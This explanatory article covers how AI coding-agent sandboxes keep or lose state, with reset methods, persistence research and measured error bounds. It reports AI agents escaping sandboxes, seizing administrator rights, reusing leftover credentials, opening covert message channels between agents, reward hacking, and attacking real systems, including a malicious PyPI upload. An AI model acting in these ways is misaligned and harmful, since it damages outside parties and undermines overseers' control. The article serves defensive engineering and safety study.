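# Ephemeral and persistent state in AI agent sandboxes

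## What a sandbox session is and where its state is kept

An AI agent is a program in which a language model selects an action, such as running a command or editing a file, receives the result, and selects the next action. Agents that write code usually act inside a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine with its own filesystem. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, while a container is lighter and usually shares its host machine's operating-system kernel. A session is one run of an agent in a sandbox, from start to teardown. Most operators treat the sandbox as disposable and reset it between sessions, either by discarding its writable state or by restoring that state to a known starting point.

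State that disappears in a reset is ephemeral. Surviving state is anything written during one session that a later session, job or person can read or run. Some of it is the intended result of the work, such as a coding agent's fix, which must outlast the sandbox to be useful. A session can also leave behind state nobody asked for, and whether a reset removes it depends on where it is stored.

### One session, from base image to teardown

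Suppose a web application rejects 29 February as a date of birth, and a developer assigns the bug to a cloud coding agent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all sell such a service, and their documentation describes much the same sequence of steps.

The service first starts a machine from a base image, a prepared filesystem that holds the operating system and common tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gets a fresh virtual machine running Ubuntu 24.04 with language runtimes, databases and Docker already installed, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. The service then clones the repository, copying the project's files and history from GitHub. Besides source code, the clone can include an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent reads as guidance when it starts, and hooks, which are commands that a tool runs automatically at a set event.

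Next, a setup script installs the project's dependencies, and the service applies its network rules. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the setup script for its Codex agent has internet access and can use stored secrets. The service then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off internet access before the agent starts. OpenAI and Anthropic both save the result of setup and start later sessions from the saved copy, which OpenAI keeps for up to 12 hours and Anthropic for roughly seven days. So a "fresh" machine may well contain files from an earlier setup run.

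The agent then works in a loop. It searches for the date check, runs the tests, edits a function and runs the tests again. It might also install an extra testing package, start a database in the background and fill a directory with build output. When it stops, Claude Code pushes a branch to GitHub for the developer to review. Codex shows a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new files, from which the developer can open a pull request (a proposal to merge the change).

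The vendors differ most in how they handle teardown. According to Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle*, Mistral deletes a Vibe Code Web sandbox when the session stops, fails or times out, with limits of 24 hours in total and three hours of waiting for a reply. Build output is lost unless the agent committed it to the repository, but branches, pull requests and the session's history are kept. Anthropic also reclaims the virtual machine after a period of inactivity, but a developer who reopens the session gets a new machine with the old conversation restored, though not any shell commands that were still running. If each sandbox counts as a separate session, that conversation spans two sessions.

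### The layers of state

By the time the agent fixes the date bug, it may have written to several kinds of storage, and resetting the filesystem clears only some of them.

| Layer | In the example | Does a filesystem reset clear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Process memory | The database running in the background | Only if the reset also stops the processes |
| The sandbox's writable disk | Edited files, the extra package, build output | Yes |
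| Mounted storage | A shared download folder attached from outside | No |
| Services reached over the network | The pushed branch, a comment on the bug report | No |
| The model's context | The conversation and the command output in it | Only if the agent program stores it on the sandbox's disk |
| The model's weights | Normally unchanged | No |

Process memory and disk make up the sandbox itself. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves and restores both within milliseconds, and they argue that the two have to be saved and restored together. If an operator rolls back only the files, a program that is still running holds in memory the contents of files that no longer exist. Destroying the whole machine avoids this problem, but less complete resets may not, and they vary considerably in how much they clear.

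A mount is a folder or disk outside the sandbox that the operator attaches to it. It looks like any other directory from inside, so it is easy to forget that files written there are stored outside the sandbox and remain after it is deleted. Network services also keep state outside the sandbox. For example, a branch pushed to GitHub stays on GitHub's servers when the sandbox is deleted.

The context is the text the model reads at each step: its instructions, the conversation so far, and the output of commands. Dong and colleagues point out that early text-only agents could undo a step by cutting the end off this text, but when a coding agent deletes a file or installs a package, it changes a disk, and editing the conversation does not undo that change. Wiping the disk does not necessarily wipe the conversation, either. How much of the conversation is kept between sessions depends largely on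 the agent program. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, lists five agents, among them SWE-agent and OpenHands, that keep no memory between sessions, while OpenCode saves every message and tool output in a database so that a user can resume with full context.

Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. An ordinary session reads them without changing them. The exception is reinforcement learning, in which the developer runs the model in sandboxes to adjust its weights according to how well it did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which complex forms of cheating became more common and the training then reinforced them. Resetting every sandbox's disk would not have undone that change to the weights.

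### When an effect outlives its session

Three conditions have to hold together for an effect to outlast the session that caused it:

1. The session wrote something.
2. Nothing erased it, at teardown or afterwards.
3. A later process reads it or runs it.

In the example, the extra testing package does not survive erasure, because it was stored on the sandbox's disk. A log file that the agent copied to a mounted folder survives, but has no effect until something opens it. The pushed branch can meet all three conditions, because it is stored on GitHub and the next session that starts from it, or the next automated job that tests it, will read and run what the agent wrote. This is the intended result for the date fix, but any other changes on the branch will be read and run too.

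Every condition is necessary, so breaking one is enough. A reset only affects whether state is erased. Permissions can stop the write, and rules about what an agent or a build job loads can stop the later read.

Malware analysts use a similar calculation. *pokiSEC* (2025) presents a sandbox for running malware samples and then emptying the container's writable layer. It expresses the probability that malware persists after teardown as the probability that state got outside the container multiplied by the probability of later re-attachment. (The second probability must be conditional on state having got out for the multiplication to be valid.) It therefore recommends a default of attaching host folders read-only or not at all.

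In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 486 cases set in online shopping, travel and finance. In each case the agent received a request carrying an attacker's text. The researchers then ended the session, discarded the conversation, kept the sandbox's stored state and sent a harmless request in a new session. The agent wrote the attacker's material into storage in 77.4% of attempts. A later session loaded it in 86.3% of those cases, and the loaded material then produced the result the attacker wanted 64.6% of the time. The full attack worked in 41.9% of attempts. Because the researchers deliberately kept the stored state, these figures show what leftover state can do, but not how often resets fail.

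Where the material was stored made a large difference to the third condition. Planted material came back every time when the agent loaded the store automatically at the start of a session, but only about half the time when the agent had to look it up. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are loaded automatically, which is one reason to worry more about a change to one of them than about a stray text file.

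Xie and colleagues also distinguish between loading planted material and acting on it. Planted false facts succeeded in 73.6% of attempts. Attempts to change the agent's preferences succeeded in only 6.8%, and often failed because the agent kept to its existing criteria. This offers some reassurance when the surviving state is text, but a hook or scheduled script takes effect when it runs, without the agent having to accept it. The third condition should therefore count as met once a later session loads the material, whatever the current model does with it.

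### Persistence, and why sandboxes became disposable

Security engineers called this persistence long before coding agents existed. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, lists persistence as a tactic, or attacker's goal, and defines it as the techniques an intruder can use to "keep access to systems across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". Tearing down a sandbox is one such interruption. The catalogue's examples include adding a login key to a machine, editing the scripts that run when a user logs in, and adding new credentials to a cloud account. On a disposable machine, the login key and the edited script disappear with the disk, but the cloud credential still works because it belongs to an account held elsewhere.

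MITRE's definition of persistence assumes an adversary who wants continued access. With agents, it makes sense to use the word more broadly, for any effect that outlasts the session that caused it, whether or not anybody intended it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a security analysis of the add-on packages known as Skills, uses the word similarly, for any attack that writes to a durable location so that the effect outlasts the session and, usually, the removal of the Skill that caused it.

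Disposable machines became the usual answer because discarding the whole disk removes the need to search it for changes. An operator who has run unknown code would otherwise have to check every place on MITRE's long list, and could still miss some changes because they can be tiny. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues measured, an average step altered about 0.005% of the filesystem.

Software build systems adopted the practice early. An early version of SLSA, a standard for protecting the software supply chain, required an ephemeral build environment at the two strictest of its four levels. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* advises teams that run their own build machines for public repositories to destroy the environment after each job to prevent persistence. GitHub starts a new virtual machine for each of its hosted runners, which execute such jobs, except for single-CPU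 runners, which are containers on a shared machine.

Code written by language models fitted the same pattern. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's original Codex model, describes a sandbox for testing generated programs. The sandbox was meant to stop those programs from modifying a host, gaining persistence on it, or taking data from it, because public code has unknown intent and generated code is often wrong. Current advice still compares sandboxes to build systems. Mistral's *Sandbox environment* tells users to treat the agent's sandbox like a CI job (an automated build or test run) and to keep production secrets out of it.

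### Where unwanted surviving state comes from

Much of this state is accidental residue. In a January 2026 guide to testing agents, Anthropic reported that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the git history left over from previous trials. Residue can also be dangerous. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a user who is debugging a connection and asks the agent to read a configuration file and save the main findings, which include passwords or access keys, to its notes. Weeks later, the agent repeats them in response to an innocent question about that debugging session.

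Another origin is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in a web page, an email or, in the running example, the bug report itself, and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The same work on Claw-like agents gives a case in which an agent saves a note built from attacker-controlled content. When the user later asks for a configuration review, the note makes the agent more likely to leave sensitive values visible, though the user never asked for that.

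The remaining origin is an agent pursuing a goal its operators did not intend. In an incident in summer 2026, OpenAI found that agents meant to work in isolation had left notes in a shared package service, where other agents read them.

The same test applies to all three kinds of state, but they warrant different levels of suspicion. Residue is usually where ordinary tools put it, so an operator who knows the tools can list most of the places to check. An attacker writing an injection will aim for a location the next session is sure to load. An agent working towards its own goal can try one location after another while it runs, including ones nobody had thought of as storage.

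## What wiping the filesystem prevents and what it leaves possible

Docker sells sandboxes for coding agents and says in *Sandboxes* that they "leave nothing behind". By default, the agents run commands without asking a person for approval, because "the sandbox is the safety, not the prompt".

This section assumes a perfect reset, in which the operator destroys the whole machine, including its memory and disk, when a session ends and starts the next session from a base image that no agent has touched. Many real resets are less thorough, but anything that survives a perfect reset will also survive a partial one.

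| Threat | Does a perfect reset stop it? | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Planted files and altered tools on the sandbox's disk | Yes, for later sessions | Keep the base image clean |
| Background processes | Yes, because the machine ends too | Look for processes started on other machines |
| Secrets left on disk | Yes, for that copy | Revoke any secret the agent could have sent elsewhere |
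| One user's data reaching the next user | Yes, if the data was only on the machine | Separate shared storage by user |
| Gradual drift from the intended setup | Mostly | Fix the versions that setup installs |
| Harm to outside systems during the session | No | Limit what the agent can reach |
| Data already sent out | No | Replace exposed secrets |
| Writes to outside services | No | Undo each one at the service, if possible |
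| The same behaviour in a new session | No | Change the task, the instructions or the model |

### Threats that a perfect reset stops

Resets work best against planted files and altered tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI also describes an earlier training task in which an agent had to set the time on a social media post through an interface that had no such function. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights and rewrote a system file to give itself the same rights. Discarding the disk removes such a change even if the operator never noticed it.

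Destroying a machine stops the background processes running on it, but not those an agent has started on other machines. During the Hugging Face incident, the agents started a script on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds. Destroying the agents' own sandboxes would not have stopped that script.

Deleting a secret from the disk keeps later sessions from finding it there. Claude Code stores its login token in the container's home directory, and rebuilding the container discards that directory by default, according to Anthropic's *Development containers*. Engineers then have to sign in again. Anthropic also explains how to avoid this by keeping the token on a mounted volume, which makes it available to later sessions. Deleting a token does not cancel it, so if the agent sent a copy elsewhere, the copy works until the token expires or somebody revokes it.

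Giving each customer a new machine provides similar protection against one customer's files reaching the next, but only for data stored on the machine itself. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a shared cache and used it to regain administrator access.

Drift is gradual and usually unintentional. An agent upgrades a library one week and changes a setting the next, and after a few months the machine no longer matches the setup its operator wrote down. A reset clears these changes, but two clean machines can still differ. For example, Anthropic's add-on for development containers installs the latest version of Claude Code at each build, and Claude Code then updates itself, so an operator who wants identical sessions has to specify a version and turn off updates.

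### Harm done before the reset

A reset happens at the end of a session, so it cannot undo anything the agent has already done outside the sandbox. Restoring the base image also does not recover lost work, such as a day's uncommitted changes that the agent deleted.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described an offline simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. In one case, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 built a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, treating the upload as part of the simulation. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. It took credentials from one of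 them, which belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware. Destroying the test machine right after the upload would have left the package on PyPI. Removing the package from PyPI prevented further downloads but did not undo its effects on the 15 systems that had already run it.

Wiping the filesystem does not recall data that has already left the sandbox. OpenAI's agents obtained production credentials from Hugging Face and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Hugging Face could make the stolen credentials useless by replacing them, and had already replaced two when OpenAI got in touch, but it could not do the same for source code that someone else had copied.

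The same limits apply to an ordinary coding session. Anthropic warns in *Choose a sandbox environment* that any setup with outbound network access can leak whatever the agent can read, and that an agent can modify any project code that the operator mounts as writable. Neither requires the agent to break out of the sandbox, because the operator has deliberately provided the connection and the mount.

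### The same behaviour from a clean start

A new session usually starts with the same model and instructions, and often the same task, so it can repeat what the last one did even if the last one left nothing behind.

Suppose the report of the 29 February bug contains a prompt injection. The operator destroys the sandbox, the developer assigns the bug again, and a new agent reads the same report. No session wrote the injected text, so this is not persistence as defined above, but the harm may well happen again.

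In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 was assigned to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. When the model could not find its target on the test network, it found the real site and attacked that instead. InfoQ (2026) reported that it did so in four separate runs. The confusion came from the name in the task, which a reset would not have changed.

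Repeated runs can also be used to estimate how often a behaviour will recur. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If each session independently has a probability p of such an act, the chance of at least one in n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 9/43, or about 21%, the chance over ten sessions is about 90%. A reset does not reduce p, but it makes the assumption of independence more reasonable, because one session can no longer leave something on the disk that raises the risk in the next.

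OpenAI's report describes an agent in a cybersecurity evaluation that gained root access (full administrator control) within the virtual machine hosting its sandbox on 9 July. Later that night, a second agent gained the same access. OpenAI says it did so independently, but agents were by then exchanging messages through the shared package service, so the evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would provide. Still, one would expect this result when two copies of a model face similar problems on similar machines. To stop the second agent, OpenAI would have had to close the security hole, because a new sandbox on the same platform would have had it too.

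OpenAI also found that unsolved tasks tended to trigger the behaviour. The evaluation, called ExploitGym, asks models to exploit software vulnerabilities. In OpenAI's tests, no model has ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to take part.

If a task was impossible with the tools provided, wiping the sandbox after a bad session and trying again leaves the next agent with the same reason to look for a way around its restrictions. In May, one of the first agents to tamper with the package service was working on a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive links, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access. Providing the linked files would have removed the reason for the attempt.

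Changing the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and the harness (the program that runs the model and supplies its tools) can also have a large effect. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the system prompt and harness from its commercial products instead of the simpler versions it uses for research.

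The choice of model also matters. Anthropic found that in the incidents it disclosed in July, an older model sometimes continued its attack after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet, while Anthropic's latest model stopped once it recognised this.

### How training carries behaviour across resets

Reinforcement learning, the exception to the rule that sessions leave a model's weights unchanged, works in a cycle:

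1. An agent attempts a task in a sandbox.
2. A grader scores the result.
3. The training program adjusts the weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely.
4. The developer discards the sandbox and starts another, in which the adjusted model works on a new task.

Training requires the score and the record of the agent's steps, so both have to leave the sandbox. Even a perfect reset can't stop information from getting out this way.

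The agent that gave itself administrator rights to change the time on a post received a positive reward. Another agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, also received one. It found a way to write files into the environment where the original was stored and copied the answer from there. OpenAI did not intend to reward either method.

OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning from training. In one of the runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the incident, unauthorised probing of infrastructure became more common as training went on. Models were especially likely to do this when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

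The message board may be another example. In May, agents started leaving notes for one another as files in the package service. OpenAI took the service offline in early July and replaced it with a rebuilt version. Two days after that version came online, agents created a new board by writing messages in directory names. They were running a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed.

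Agents had invented the first board with no example to follow, so they could have invented another without the model having learned from the first. However, OpenAI found rare cases in which agents improvised ways to communicate during training, and thinks that rewarding this behaviour probably made a message board a more obvious idea later. It traces the habit to training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents was useful. Running the same evaluation with a copy of the model saved before May would help to show how much the first board contributed.

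To undo a change in the weights, a developer has to retrain the model, return to an earlier saved copy or stop using it. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it on 25 July. A company that uses somebody else's model has less control, but it can treat each new version as a change to its own setup and repeat its safety tests, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

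### How often current models use a way out

Anthropic tested this before it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists how often each model used credentials or files that Anthropic had placed outside the sandbox:

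| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate for Mythos 5.2 is less than a tenth of the rate for Mythos 5, so the choice of model can greatly affect what happens in an imperfect sandbox. These figures measure how often a model uses an opening, and are weak evidence of whether it could break a well-built sandbox. The rate is probably lower in ordinary work, since most coding tasks do not require the agent to leave the sandbox.

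However, 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is more than 50, and a large company might run 1,800 agent sessions in a day. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, except Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model. Anthropic says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. If the model behaved well partly because it suspected a test, the rate in real use could be higher.

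Reports from less artificial settings are mixed. An external testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated as low severity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case of a model breaking through the company's own sandbox software to reach forbidden external resources. Models did exploit several misconfigurations, but they did not compromise any system outside the sandbox.

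Anthropic also searched roughly 481 million of its models' transcripts for incidents like the three it had disclosed in July. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it found those three, one more, and nothing else as serious. All four happened in evaluations that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The search suggests that serious incidents are rare, although many of the transcripts presumably came from sandboxes the models could not get out of.

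### Whether a disposable sandbox can replace approval prompts

Many coding agents ask a person to approve certain commands before running them. Docker says agents in its sandboxes cannot harm the user's computer, so users can drop these prompts and "let them run free".

Each of Docker's sandboxes is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so an agent that installs a bad package or deletes a system file damages only a machine the operator was going to throw away. Asking a person to approve hundreds of such commands therefore adds little protection for the computer itself, and the person may well stop reading them.

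But approval prompts also cover actions that have effects outside the sandbox. Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments distinguishes permission rules, which decide whether an action runs, from isolation, which limits what the action can reach. A reset happens only after the action has taken effect. In the PyPI case, a prompt would have let someone refuse the upload, which destroying the sandbox afterwards could not undo.

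Besides discarding virtual machines, Docker's product blocks network addresses, files and secrets that the operator has not allowed, and it keeps the real credentials outside the virtual machine. These restrictions protect outside services more than disposability does, but they still have to let the agent do its job. If that job includes pushing code to GitHub, an agent that cannot read the GitHub token may still be able to push harmful code through a proxy that holds the token.

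Anthropic also lets users turn off permission prompts inside a container, but with more caution. Its guide to development containers warns that a malicious project could then send out anything in the container, including Claude Code's own credentials. It advises using these containers only with trusted repositories, restricting the network, and monitoring the agent.

Human review has its own weaknesses. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the agents' activity in late June, before the Hugging Face break-in, and advised that the evaluation could continue. Review can also be automated. In one Codex mode, a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions and either blocks the risky ones or asks the user. OpenAI tested this on records from the incident and found that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI already knew that those records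 contained dangerous behaviour, so the test does not show how often the reviewer would interrupt harmless work.

In a disposable sandbox, an agent can install packages, edit files and run tests without asking for approval, as long as the operator will destroy everything those commands can change. Actions such as publishing a package, pushing to a shared branch or using a credential for an outside account have effects that a reset won't undo. They should need approval from a person or a separate reviewing model, unless the operator has restricted them so tightly that even the worst result would be acceptable.

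## Ways to reset a sandbox and how completely each one works

Destroying the machine after every session is the safest reset, but a new machine takes time to start and prepare, so operators often clean the old one instead. The quicker cleaning methods can leave a lot of state behind.

Leftover state can spoil the next session even if nobody planted it. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks that an earlier agent had declared finished but got wrong. The new agents received the original request and the earlier agent's files, with no warning that the work was faulty. Five models' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than from a clean start on one set of tasks, and 20.6 to 34.9 points lower on another. In most of the failed runs on the first set, the same tests were failing at the end as at the start. The researchers used only failed attempts,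 so the figures don't show the effect of inheriting good work. But an operator who retries a failed task without a reset puts the next agent in the same position.

Residue also makes test results harder to trust. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which describes a system for measuring agents, warns that hidden state from earlier tasks can make results depend on task order.

### Six methods compared

The table lists the methods roughly from least to most thorough. Most of the times come from Dong and colleagues, who built DeltaBox. Others come from *Sandman*, a paper by Yan, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2026) that describes a service for running sandboxes to train coding agents. The times don't include installing a project's dependencies.

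| Method | What it clears | What it misses | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git reset and clean | Changes to the project's files | Git hooks, system packages, home directory, processes | 0.1–1 s |
| Deleting temporary files | The folders the operator lists | Everything elsewhere | Depends on the number of files |
| Recreating the container | Its writable disk and processes | Mounts, the host's kernel | 1–10 s, or longer if the host must download the image |
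| Restoring a disk snapshot | Every later change to that disk | Running processes, faults already in the snapshot | 0.01–1 s |
| Restoring disk and memory | Later changes to files and processes | Mounts, faults already in the snapshot | About 2 ms in DeltaBox, 0.4–0.6 s for a whole virtual machine |
| Starting a new virtual machine | Disk, memory and kernel | Mounts, faults in the base image | About 0.1 s from a prepared snapshot, longer with a full boot |

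None of these methods reverses a change to an outside service.

### Cleaning up inside the sandbox

The command `git reset --hard` returns the files Git tracks to a chosen commit. By default it uses the current commit, which the agent may have made, so the operator should name the commit the session started from.

Removing new files takes a second command, `git clean`, which works from the current directory downwards. According to Git's manual, it needs `-d` to remove new directories and a second `-f` to remove repositories nested inside the project. It also keeps files the project tells Git to ignore unless the operator adds `-x`, which the manual suggests for clearing build products. Ignored folders often also contain installed packages, which the next session may run if they are left in place.

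Even with every option, the two commands clean only the project's working files. They don't change hooks or settings in the repository's `.git` directory, software installed elsewhere, the home directory or running processes.

Resetting to the last commit can also remove too much. Some of the task images that Yan and colleagues used came with uncommitted edits that were part of the intended starting point, and a reset would have deleted them. An early version of Amazon's own check had a related problem. It relied on Git's list of modified files, so it missed further edits to files already on the list.

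The undo features in coding agents may cover even less. Claude Code can undo a bad edit by rewinding files that the agent changed with its editing tools, but this does not reset the sandbox. Anthropic warns that the feature does not track files changed by shell commands, and says that rewinding files in the developer kit leaves the conversation intact.

Deleting temporary files removes test caches and scratch data, but only from folders the operator listed. An agent's change to a shell start-up file in the home directory will remain. The operator should also stop the sandbox's processes first, because on Linux a program can keep using a deleted file that it already has open. Deleting too much can also cause problems, as when a workspace-wiping routine at Amazon deleted the task's repository. `git reset` could not restore it, so the service had to create new sandboxes.

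### Replacing the container or restoring its disk

Deleting a container and creating another from the same image discards the writable disk layer and ends the container's processes. Restarting the existing container is easily mistaken for the same reset, but it ends only the processes and keeps the disk layer.

Mounted folders and the host's kernel survive both operations. At Amazon, code written by the models runs as root inside such containers, and Yan and colleagues do not claim that their setup would withstand a malicious workload on the same host. If a program escapes from its container and alters the host, replacing the container does not undo the changes.

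Documentation often covers little beyond the container. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026), which reviews how agent benchmarks document their runs, describes a case where the sources explicitly describe resetting the container but give weaker evidence about state outside it.

Creating a container takes much longer when the host has to download the image first. In Amazon's records, the median time was 17.4 seconds with a download and 4.1 seconds without one. Storing common images on each host is therefore an easy way to create fresh containers faster.

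A disk snapshot is a saved copy of a whole disk, so restoring it reverses changes to system files and packages as well as to the project. Systems such as Btrfs and LVM avoid copying unchanged data and can save a snapshot in 10 to 100 milliseconds. Unlike recreating a container, restoring a disk does not stop running programs. It also brings back any fault saved in the snapshot, so a vendor that starts many sessions from one snapshot puts the fault in all of them.

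### Restoring disk and memory together

Suppose the agent fixing the 29 February bug is running a test server that has loaded the edited date function. If the operator restores only the files, the disk will contain the old function, but the server will keep using the edited one. A test could then pass against code that is no longer on disk.

Restoring only the processes causes the opposite problem. The restored server might have version 1 of a library in memory while the disk still contains version 2. When the server loads another part of the library from disk, the two versions may not work together.

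Saving both is not enough if the copies come from different moments. DeltaBox avoids this as follows:

1. It waits until the agent has finished an action and no file is half-written.
2. It freezes the current layer of file changes and puts a new writable layer on top.
3. It makes a frozen copy of the agent's process. The copy shares memory with the original until one of them changes it.
4. To go back, it ends the current process, switches to the old file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy. The new process receives no commands until both parts are ready.

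DeltaBox takes about 11 milliseconds to save, which it does while the agent waits for the model's next response, and 1.86 milliseconds on average to restore. In the same tests, E2B, a sandbox system that saves whole virtual machines, took 1.07 seconds to save and 0.42 seconds to restore. Copying back the original files, restarting the agent and repeating its earlier commands took about 14 seconds.

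DeltaBox is fast partly because it saves less state. It does not save the virtual machine's kernel, files outside the project folder it manages, or the separate program that handles network connections. This suits an agent that tries several approaches to one task and returns to the best, but it would be a poor way to separate two customers.

Mismatches are common when a tool restores files and conversation separately. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, ran 347 tasks on each of five systems and then returned each run to a randomly chosen checkpoint. They looked for restored parts that came from different moments and that mattered for the task:

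| System | What it restores | Runs with parts from different moments |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Project files and the latest conversation turn | 240 of 347 |
| Cline | Project files, task history or both | 249 of 347 |
| E2B | The sandbox's whole disk and memory | 0 of 347 |

Wu and colleagues caution against reading the results as a security ranking because the systems save checkpoints at different times. E2B's zero is still the expected result for a system that saves disk and memory at the same instant.

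In their example of a harmful mismatch, an agent repairs a vulnerable file, runs the tests and notes in its conversation that they passed. If someone then restores the unrepaired file but keeps the conversation, the agent may submit the vulnerable version without rerunning the tests.

Even a complete snapshot does not capture the state of outside services. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. When the agent acted before recording the action, 90 workflows failed after recovery, typically by repeating the action. When it recorded the action first, 93 failed because the agent skipped an action it had never taken. One remedy is to give each request a unique identifier so that the service can recognise a repeat and ignore it.

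### Starting a new virtual machine

A new virtual machine has its own kernel, memory and disk, so nothing the last session did inside the old one carries over. Replacing the virtual machine is therefore the closest of the six methods to the perfect reset described earlier.

Starting a new machine can also be quick. In Amazon's tests, CubeSandbox, an open-source system, created small virtual machines in a median of 0.08 seconds, although 123 of 603 were not ready for their first command and needed a retry. CubeSandbox is this fast because it restores a snapshot of a machine that has already started. "Starting a new machine" and "restoring disk and memory" can therefore be the same operation, and the result is clean only if no agent had used the machine before the snapshot.

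Virtual machines also restrict where an operator can run sandboxes. Amazon used containers partly because giving each sandbox its own virtual machine would have required either physical servers without a virtualisation layer or support for running one virtual machine inside another.

The larger drawback of a reset is often the loss of a prepared environment. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that destroys idle sandboxes to free memory and rebuilds them when the agent needs to act again. With one agent running, keeping the sandbox was faster. With 20 on the same host, the idle sandboxes used so much memory that keeping them was no longer faster.

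TenonAgent destroys a sandbox only after it has saved the agent's files and confirmed that no running process or open connection contains anything the task still needs. If any check fails, it keeps the sandbox, which makes sense when the aim is to protect unfinished work. A reset between sessions has the opposite aim, so it should destroy the sandbox by default if any check fails or returns no result.

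### Checked reuse at Amazon

Sandman is a useful test of how completely careful cleaning can reset a sandbox. Between 3 and 17 October 2026, it created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs. Each sandbox is a pod, the unit in which the software Kubernetes starts and stops containers.

In these runs, a model tries to fix a bug in one sandbox. The training program extracts its changes as a patch, applies it in a second sandbox and runs tests there to produce a score. By default the grading sandbox is new, but Sandman can also clean and reuse one.

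When Sandman creates a reusable sandbox, it first records a baseline of things that earlier gradings had been seen to change:

- the repository, including its hooks and settings
- information about installed packages
- selected system, home and temporary files
- environment variables and the time zone
- running processes

After each grading, Sandman compares the sandbox with this baseline, restores what has changed and checks again. If it cannot restore everything, it deletes the sandbox. It also retires every sandbox after eight reuses.

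Yan and colleagues tested this with 787 gradings per method on 86 tasks, using a mixture of real patches and planted residue. A plain reset gave 64 wrong results, in all 60 gradings that followed planted residue and in four of the other 727. Checked reuse gave none.

Checked reuse caused no errors in 787 gradings of 86 tasks, but its true error rate could still be above zero. If it failed on a fraction *p* of all such tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in 86 independent tasks would be (1 − *p*)⁸⁶. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.4%, which is the upper bound the researchers report. They count tasks because gradings of the same task are not independent. If a task's tests are sensitive to something the check misses, several of its gradings could fail for the same reason. Treating all 787 gradings as independent would have given an overly optimistic bound of about 0.4%.

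The bound also applies only to residue like the kind they planted, and the baseline has known gaps. In its normal mode, the check skips shared memory and installed files more than two folders deep, so it could miss a change to a source file far inside a library. It never examines directory permissions, access-control lists or extended attributes (extra information attached to files). An attacker who knew about these gaps could exploit them.

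How often the check rejects a sandbox depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real Python projects, Sandman needed a new sandbox after 8 of 64,199 checks. On SWE-Gym, a similar collection, it needed one after 593 of 2,505 checks (23.7%), mostly because the tests had rebuilt files or changed package information. An operator who measured only SWE-bench Verified would greatly overestimate the savings from reuse on SWE-Gym.

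Restoring a sandbox to its baseline does not remove faults that were already in the baseline. One sandbox had a fault in its test-running software before anybody used it. Sandman recorded that state as normal and reused the sandbox three times. Nobody found the cause because the system deleted the sandbox before anyone inspected it.

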